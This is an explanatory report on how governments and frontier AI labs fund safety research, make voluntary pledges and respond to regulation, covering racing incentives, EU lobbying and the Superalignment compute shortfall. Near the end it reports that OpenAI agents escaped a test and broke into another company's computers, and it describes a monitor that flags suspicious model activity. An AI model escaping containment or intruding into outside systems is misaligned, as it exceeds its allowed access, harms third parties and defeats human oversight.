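# How governments and AI companies support AI safety research, and how frontier labs respond to calls for regulation

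## What AI companies are asked to do, and how their answers can be judged

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Because that level keeps rising, laws usually define a frontier model by the computing power or money used to train it. Since 2023, leaders of several of these companies have warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and governments, researchers and campaigners have pressed them to act on the warning. The companies have responded with research funding, pledges, published policies, and lobbying for and against particular laws. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026.

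Most of the dangers they name involve either misuse, where a person uses a model to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists both in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, along with serious economic disruption. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, describes pledges from 2023 in which companies had already agreed to test their models for biological, chemical and nuclear threats, for cyber capabilities and for autonomous behaviour.

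Loss of control becomes a more pressing worry if AI systems begin to build more capable successors with little or no human direction, a process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's leaders go further than most in an essay quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system (one that does what its developers intend) might escape control if it became too intelligent for humans to understand.

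### Why a company may do less than it thinks right

Competition gives even a company that believes all this a reason not to slow down and take care. In a simple example, two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to build a new model. Each can be careful, testing for months and releasing later, or careless. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, with Alder's first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) used these numbers in a table in *Against racing to AGI*, mainly with rival states in mind.

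| | Birch is careful | Birch is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder is careless | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Birch is careful, Alder gets 3 by being careful too, but 4 by being careless and reaching customers first. If Birch is careless, Alder gets 2 by being careless too, but 0 by being careful, because it loses the market and still faces the danger from Birch's model. Alder does better by being careless in either case, and the same reasoning applies to Birch. They end up with 2 each, although both would have preferred 3, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

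A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or a power to block a model, and it changes the companies' payoffs. Suppose the law fines any careless company an amount F, and assume for now that inspectors always catch carelessness. Against a careful rival, a company then gets 4 − F if it is careless and 3 if it is careful, so carelessness is worse once F exceeds 1. Against a careless rival, it gets 2 − F if it is careless and 0 if it is careful, so carelessness is worse only when F exceeds 2. A fine between 1 and 2 therefore leaves two stable outcomes, one in which both companies are careful and one in which both are careless and pay the fine. With a fine above 2, taking care is better whatever the other company does, so both companies take care, get 3 each and pay no fine.

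If inspectors catch a careless company only one time in four, the expected fine is F/4, so F must exceed 8, twice the largest prize in the table, to have the same effect. Weak inspection can therefore make a law with heavy fines ineffective.

A promise by Alder alone instead moves the two companies from 2, 2 to 0, 4. This is why OpenAI asks for shared standards that do not put the more cautious company at a disadvantage, and why a company might sincerely ask a government to restrict it. OpenAI also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

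The idea that competition can erode safety predates current AI products. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor's score is its capability minus the safety it chooses, and the highest score wins the race. Each competitor can improve its chances by reducing safety, which encourages the others to do the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this as a collective action problem in which many companies would probably prefer to take lower risks than competition allows.

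Researchers dispute how well the table describes real companies. Only the order of the numbers matters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves reject that order. They think racing is in nobody's interest because it raises the risk of disaster so much, even for the winner. If the danger to Alder itself lowers its payoff for being careless alone from 4 to 2.5, Alder does best to be careful when Birch is careful. Mutual carelessness remains stable, because 2 still beats 0, but the obstacle to mutual care is now a lack of trust rather than the temptation to gain by being careless alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a fuller model, where two firms adjust their speed continuously and a disaster ends the profits of both. Racing is the only equilibrium when the shared risk is low, racing and restraint are both possible when it is intermediate,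 and only restraint survives when it is high. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities from each other until release.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another economist, Gan (2026), models the effect of a common rule on three labs. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from another group's worked scenario and fitted the model to it.

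There is little evidence from actual behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race in which a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These findings are exploratory, since the data supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. An unsafe move also endangered only the player who made it, whereas people fear that AI could cause a disaster that affects everyone.

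Amodei answers the race argument differently in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He grants that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but claims that a company can also start a "race to the top". He says that recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. In terms of the table, he hopes the market will raise the value of being careful. He concedes that this method works best for the company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the field.

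The payoffs above don't include effects on people outside the companies. Two labs might settle on a level of care that suits them both but exposes the public to more danger than it would accept.

### What outsiders can ask for

Requests to the labs vary mainly in what happens to a company that refuses. The mildest request is to fund safety research, by paying the company's own staff to study how AI systems fail or by giving outside researchers money, computing power or access. This can produce valuable knowledge, but it doesn't limit what the company builds or sells.

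A voluntary commitment, which is a public pledge that no law obliges a company to make or keep, goes a little further. Wang and colleagues see some merit in such pledges because they let companies try out different methods, but they also list how pledges can fail. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, carry out only the convenient part, or act in a way that outsiders cannot check. Vague wording makes all of this easier, and often nobody is assigned to monitor compliance. The pledge may even lead the public to believe falsely that something has changed.

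Many labs have also published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A good framework is more exact than a pledge, but the company still writes and interprets it, and can change it.

A disclosure law requires a developer to publish its safety policies, test results or incident reports, but does not set the level of safety it must reach. A company could in principle comply by publishing an accurate account of poor practice. The law's effect would then depend on who reads the account and what they can do about it.

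An independent audit is a check by an outside body that the company does not control. One form uses embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei compares this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Governments also have safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test advanced models and study their risks. It matters a good deal whether a lab may refuse their testers or send them away.

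The most far-reaching measure is a government power to block a model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would let an authority stop a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Internal use matters because a lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Rules of this kind may also aim at pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

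This order is approximate, because a disclosure law with heavy fines could easily constrain a company more than an audit the company is free to cancel.

### Supporting regulation, supporting a bill, obeying a law

A company that says it supports regulation may mean only that some law should exist, which commits it to very little. Supporting a particular bill means accepting its thresholds, deadlines and fines, and often falling out with allies who dislike it. A company can therefore favour regulation for years and oppose every bill that comes up. This may be evasion, but some bills are badly drafted, so each objection has to be judged on its merits.

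Two companies could both call for a federal AI law while only one of them wanted it to override stricter state laws. Some supporters of a federal law want it to include preemption, which stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same subject. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei wants any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

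Whether a company complies with a law is also a separate question from whether it supported it. A company that fought a law may follow it scrupulously once it is in force, while a supporter may report as little as it legally can.

### Sincerity and adequacy

Any offer from a lab can be judged on whether the company means it and whether it would be enough if carried out. Critics often argue about both at once, but an offer can meet one standard and not the other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry police itself.

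A company's sincerity has to be judged from its conduct, because its motives can't be observed directly and its employees will disagree among themselves. One test is whether its lobbyists, and any trade associations it pays for, tell legislators what its chief executive tells the newspapers. Another is whether it gives up something that matters to it. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. That is his own estimate. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slower pace, and a slowdown that binds everybody may hurt the leader less than it hurts those trying to catch up. The third test is whether a company keeps a pledge once doing so works against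 its interests. This test takes time, and is probably the hardest to fake.

As the example of Alder and Birch shows, a company may sincerely prefer that both companies be careful and still cut corners once its rival does, so a broken pledge does not by itself prove bad faith. A company that blames the race for its own carelessness is harder to excuse if it also opposes every rule that might end the race.

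Adequacy depends on scope (which companies, which models, and whether the rule covers models in internal use), strictness (how much safety the rule requires), verification (who checks, and with what access) and enforcement (what happens to a company that fails). Motive does not affect it. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that commitments be precise, tailored to the company making them, and publicly verifiable. thezvi supports audits and risk reports but doubts that they will have "teeth", which is chiefly a concern about enforcement. Strength in one of these areas does not make up for the absence of another. A large fine deters nobody if inspectors never discover violations, and a strict rule that binds only Alder lets Birch take the market.

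Finally, suppose Alder's founders sincerely fear that one of their models will help somebody make a biological weapon. They promise to test every model before release, and they tell legislators in private the same thing they tell the public. When a test goes badly, they hold the model back for three months and lose their largest customer. But Alder's own staff run the tests, and the promise doesn't bind other companies. Birch, which made no promises, releases an equally dangerous model in the same month.

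Birch's managers think the danger is imaginary, but they back a bill for mandatory outside audits because they expect the fees to ruin their smaller competitors. This is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The bill passes and includes a power to block models. A year later, the auditors find that Birch's next model gives usable help with a pathogen, and the government stops its release.

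## 2023: calls for licensing and the White House pledges

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the US Congress to create a power roughly like the one that stopped Birch's release. Altman testified in May and Amodei in July, both before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Congress enacted neither proposal that year. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies four days before Amodei testified.

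### What Altman and Amodei asked for

At the hearing on 16 May, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make. Altman proposed three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of the hearing. He would create an agency that licenses AI work above a certain scale of capability and can revoke the licence. He would also set safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

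Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing should be. Altman thought the amount of computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, though regulators would have to adjust the threshold as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do and, when pressed, suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Small companies, open-source projects and individual researchers would not need a license. This exemption partly answers the suspicion of regulatory capture, because licensing would not burden small competitors until they tried to catch up with the leaders.

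Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences as AI approached artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work), rather than for what models could do in 2023. He said getting to that point might take a long time. Under such a rule, OpenAI might not have needed a licence for anything it was then selling.

The other witnesses disagreed about the agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed it. She wanted Congress to rely on existing regulators and to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, and for an agency that could recall a product afterwards. The law firm Pillsbury lists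 the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham as supporters of a federal AI agency.

Amodei was more detailed and more alarmed in his statement of 25 July, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023). He sorted the risks by how soon he expected them and asked senators to concentrate on those two to three years away. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could supply the steps of a biological attack that people cannot find in textbooks or through Google. The models of the time supplied some of these steps, incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would supply all of them within two to three years. He only outlined these findings and offered senators a private briefing on the rest, which was prudent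 given the subject but left the public unable to check the claim.

He made three recommendations:

- The United States should secure the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers. Anthropic and its rivals should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards for storing those models.
- New models should have to pass a battery of safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, as cars and aircraft do. Tests for national security dangers would come first.
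- The government should pay for research on how to measure AI systems, because it was hard to discover all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing it widely. Amodei proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, oversee the testing.

Amodei, who had signed the White House pledges for Anthropic the week before, told the senators that a law could go further. The pledges committed companies to test their models, while a law could apply to every developer and require models to pass those tests. He warned that such standards might slow AI development substantially, but said this "may be a necessary outcome".

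Both proposals would have created binding rules that could block models. Altman's licence would cover a developer's work above a threshold, while Amodei's tests would apply to each new model, starting before its training was finished. But neither man brought a draft bill that specified the threshold and a fine for crossing it. The European Union already had a draft, and OpenAI's dealings with it are better evidence of what the company would accept.

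### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the drafts placed heavy duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on high-risk systems. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reports on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022, and that September the company sent EU officials a seven-page white paper on the draft. The table compares OpenAI's main requests with the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, which still faced a final round of negotiations.

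| What OpenAI sought | What followed |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, should not count as high risk in themselves | The approved text had no such wording, and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties |
| Lawmakers should drop an amendment that made a system high risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work | The approved text did not contain the amendment |
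| Minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should escape the high-risk class | Lawmakers added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions |
| Providers should be able to make safety updates quickly, without first waiting for a long official assessment | Perrigo reports no result |

The duties for foundation models (powerful systems trained on large quantities of data) included assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing copyrighted material used in training. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the new category.

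Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read the white paper at TIME's request, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for." Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems, and wanted the strictest ones to fall on companies that apply such a system to a high-risk use. The documents show that the text moved closer to what OpenAI wanted, but not how much OpenAI had to do with it.

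OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman's appearance in the Senate and two months before it released ChatGPT, so the paper can't prove that the company was telling Brussels and Washington different things at the same time. The main evidence for the spring of 2023 is Altman's public statements. On 24 May, eight days after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, as Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023). He called the current draft over-regulation and said he had heard that lawmakers would pull it back. Daily Sabah quotes Dragos Tudorache, who led the drafting in the Parliament, as seeing no dilution "anytime soon", and reports that the EU's industry chief, Thierry Breton, said the draft was not for negotiation. By that Friday Altman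 was saying that OpenAI had no plans to leave, which the German broadcaster DW called a U-turn.

Altman's request to Congress can be reconciled with the white paper. He told the Senate that he wanted duties to depend on what a model could do. The white paper argued that GPT-3 was not dangerous by itself, and that the risk lay in particular uses of it. Someone who believes GPT-3 fell well below any sensible threshold can hold both views, and Altman's answer to Hirono suggests that he believed this.

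The white paper's discussion of OpenAI's own precautions is harder to defend. It describes them at length, calls them industry-leading, and appears to offer them as a reason not to treat the company's systems as high risk. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaigner who read it for TIME, took this as a request to let OpenAI regulate itself, and complained that the company boasted of its safeguards but resisted lawmakers' proposals to make them the legal minimum. A Commission source who knew about the June 2022 meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI had not said "what good regulation should look like". OpenAI replied that policymakers had invited its comments in 2022, that the draft had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

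On this record, OpenAI favoured strict rules for future models and lighter ones for the products it already sold. That may be a reasonable view of where the danger lay, but it also burdened the company least at the time.

### The eight commitments

The White House announced its agreement with the first seven companies on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. Elon Musk's xAI is not among the sixteen.

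Wang and colleagues describe what the companies promised. The last column below covers how well an outsider could tell whether a company had kept its promises.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | Internal and external tests for weapons, cyber, autonomy, societal and national security risks | Whether published tests cover the listed risks; the text sets no amount of testing and no pass mark |
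| Information sharing | Telling other companies and governments about dangers and about attempts to defeat safeguards | Whether a company belongs to a forum, but rarely what it shares there |
| Security of model weights | Cybersecurity, a programme against insider threats, and limits on staff access | Little, although the measures are concrete, because companies tend to keep them secret |
| Reports from outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes for people who find flaws | Whether a scheme exists and covers AI systems |
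| Provenance | Watermarks or other marks of origin on AI-made sound and images, and tools to recognise them | Whether the marks and tools exist |
| Public reporting | Publishing each model's capabilities, limits, proper and improper uses, and safety tests | Whether the reports exist, though not how thorough they must be |
| Research on societal risks | Empowering trust and safety teams, and advancing safety research, privacy and child protection | Very little, since the text gives no measure of any of these |
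| Society's greatest challenges | Supporting work on problems such as climate change and cancer, training, and public understanding of AI | Very little, since almost any project would count |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a theft would make several of the other promises less effective.

The wording also limited which models the pledges covered. The July version applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release an untested model about as powerful as GPT-4 without breaking its pledge. In September the White House changed the benchmark to each signatory's own best model, which extended the pledges to models from companies well behind the leaders. All signatories said they intended to follow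 the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but the White House set up no system to monitor compliance in the meantime.

### How the sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 judgements in all, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team names the vagueness of the promises as a core reason for the disagreements.

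OpenAI, for example, scored 25 out of 30, or 83.3 percent. It got 2 of 3 points, or 66.7 percent, for the commitment on model weights, which has three indicators. OpenAI had published enough about its cybersecurity for weights and its limits on staff access, but the researchers did not find sufficient evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. It got all 13 points available for red-teaming, information sharing, reports from outsiders and provenance. It also got 5 of 7 for public reporting, 3 of 4 for research on societal risks, and 2 of 3 for addressing society's challenges.

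Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, weighs three and a half times as much as the bounties, which have two. This makes little difference to OpenAI's score, because a plain average of its eight commitment scores would be 85.0 percent.

OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic with 80.0 percent, Google with 76.7, Microsoft with 73.3, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7 each. The average for all sixteen companies was 53.3 percent (the abstract gives 54). Apple came last with 13.3 percent, or 4 points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before.

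The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, and suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of advanced AI, had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies.

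These two findings largely overlap, because the seven early signatories are the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7 percent, below the average of the later group. One exception is not enough to separate the effect of signing early from that of being a large developer in the Forum, but Inflection's result does not support the idea that signing early mattered in itself. Forum membership also directly earned some companies a point on the indicator for a forum that shares information on risks, but one indicator can account for at most 3.3 percentage points of a gap of almost 34.

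Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got 2 points each, and Amazon and Google got 1 each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48. The results section also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that would require 11 points. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider risk.

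Elsewhere, the companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interest. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have advertised anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two that had tested for every risk on the White House's list. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

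### What a zero means

The main objection to the study is that it counts undisclosed work as undone, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might have good reason to keep an excellent insider-threat programme secret, and it would get the same zero as a company without one. It might also lack permission to reveal what it has told a government. The average of 53.3 percent is therefore not the share of promises the companies kept.

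Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have done more than they showed, but argue that it is fair to judge them on what the public can see. The promises were prominent and public, and were made partly to earn public trust by companies that say they favour transparency. Because the scores rely only on the companies' own documents, a company can raise its score by publishing more. At least one company met each of the three indicators on model-weight security, which suggests that the others could disclose something without helping anyone steal the weights.

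This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability, but not of conduct. A zero is weak evidence of how a company protects its model weights. It is stronger evidence on bounties, because a company that wants strangers to report flaws has to tell them so. Half of the sixteen companies scored zero on the bounty commitment, and the average score was 34.4 percent.

The method can also produce scores that are too high. The commitment on provenance has the highest average, 92.2 percent, partly because eight companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for it. Leaving out its four indicators for those companies lowers the overall average from 53.3 to 50 percent. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations,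 although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also don't measure what the pledges changed. The researchers searched for evidence going back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for things it was doing before it signed. They recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can tell new conduct from old. Anthropic comes closest to doing this, with a web page that matches its promises to its actions. The researchers found some other companies' accounts of their own conduct unconvincing. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for a bounty programme without saying that the programme covered its AI systems.

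An earlier inquiry had similar findings. Wang and colleagues report that Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, and that all but Inflection answered. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information and on reporting by the companies or outsiders. Her inquiry also relied largely on what the companies chose to disclose.

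### After the change of administration

When the White House announced the pledges, it promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. The Biden administration also issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 that placed some mandatory requirements on developers. Donald Trump rescinded that order when he took office in January 2025 but, as Wang and colleagues note, did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments. Under their terms, the pledges were to last until regulation replaced them, so they formally remained in place. Nine of the sixteen companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

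The evidence Wang and colleagues collected ends about three weeks before Trump's inauguration, so their scores do not measure whether the companies continued to keep their promises to the White House under the new administration.

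## Government and company money for safety research, 2023–2026

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would advance AI safety research, but they did not commit a specific amount of resources. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, and had promised this work a fifth of its computing power.

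Many AI safety experiments involve training or running a large model on expensive chips, so researchers need computing power, or compute. They also need salaries and, for some questions, access to a company's unreleased models and training records. Governments can supply money and some compute, but the models and records belong to the companies.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team meant to receive this compute had never received anything close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work.

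According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI allocated its chips through a budget revised every quarter, which gave Superalignment far less than 20 percent. Between revisions, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

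The promise was also badly defined. The same source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, which could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the fourth. The table shows what share of OpenAI's compute the team would have received under each reading if OpenAI had started with 100 units in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. The growth rate and the exact amounts in the last row are invented.

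| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1, 2, 2 and then 15 units | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

Because the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, the company could keep it while giving safety a shrinking share of its compute as it grew. The last reading would also have allowed OpenAI to give the team almost nothing for three years without breaking the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period, which makes it hard to believe that the company planned to deliver the compute later.

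Kahn's six sources all spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it, though Altman said that it had never done so and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, made much the same complaint as the sources under his own name, writing when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

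The team did not get the compute that OpenAI had told the public it would get, but the sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. If so, the team suffered partly because it lost Sutskever, the only leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case OpenAI probably announced the number without arranging to provide it.

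OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would emphasize testing models under development over theories about how to make future ones safe. Three months later, Fortune (2024) published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders. He thought the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted as a safety researcher.

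### Government institutes and their grants

Governments have an economic reason to pay for this research. If Alder, the company in the earlier example, discovers how to stop a model from deceiving its users and publishes the method, Birch can use it for free. Alder bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little. Amodei sees this spillover as a strength because he hopes rivals will adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. The two views are compatible, but somebody still has to pay for the discovery before rivals can adopt it.

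In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and directed it towards threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and serious crime, and away from questions of bias.

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST, the agency that Amodei had wanted to oversee testing. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget, much less than Britain gave its institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre remained responsible for testing models for national security risks, under voluntary agreements with companies. It also became the industry's main contact in government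 and took on the job of resisting foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. Canada opened an institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

Public money also goes to researchers outside these institutes. The US National Science Foundation began a $20 million programme on safe machine-learning systems in 2023, partly funded by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a larger scheme, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The scheme pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

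Funding for the UK's international AI safety coalition reached £27 million in February 2026. The original funders included Canada's safety institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Later funders included OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's safety institute. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million but gives no separate figure for Microsoft or Anthropic. OpenAI supplied about 21 percent of the total and almost half of the £12 million added since the launch.

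More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied in the first funding round, according to the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 60 projects received grants. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, which suggests that the field could use more money, although many of the rejected proposals may have been poor. The 41 shortlisted proposals that received no grant are better evidence that good work went unfunded.

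Three of the winners show how widely the fund interprets its subject:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive people or pursue hidden aims.
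- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are studying, among other things, how a system's behaviour changes when its designers make it remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might allow developers to predict and steer what kind of model they will get.

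According to its website, The Alignment Project offers individual researchers up to £1 million and awarded £27 million in its first round. In February, however, AISI and the government described £27 million as the total available, with a second round due in the summer. If the first 60 projects received all of it, the average grant was £450,000.

Companies have also run their own grant schemes. In October 2023 the members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside research, including work on better ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. That December OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered another $10 million for work on controlling superhuman systems, some of it as fellowships for graduate students. Since late 2024 Anthropic has run a fellowship programme that pays people from outside the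 company to spend several months on safety research under its staff's guidance.

### Chips and staff moved in 2026

OpenAI resumed giving figures for safety compute in the summer of 2026, after its agents had escaped a test and broken into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, reports that at the end of July OpenAI closed the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in separate teams took over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. This may have preserved much of the work, but the company's head of safety and its ethics lead also left around that time.

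In August, OpenAI estimated that a new monitoring system would add about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covered, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. The figure happens to match the promise of 2023, but Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI was not devoting 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. Detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and they pass suspicious cases to increasingly powerful AI agents, which investigate them. The amount of extra compute varies a good deal with the kind of work.

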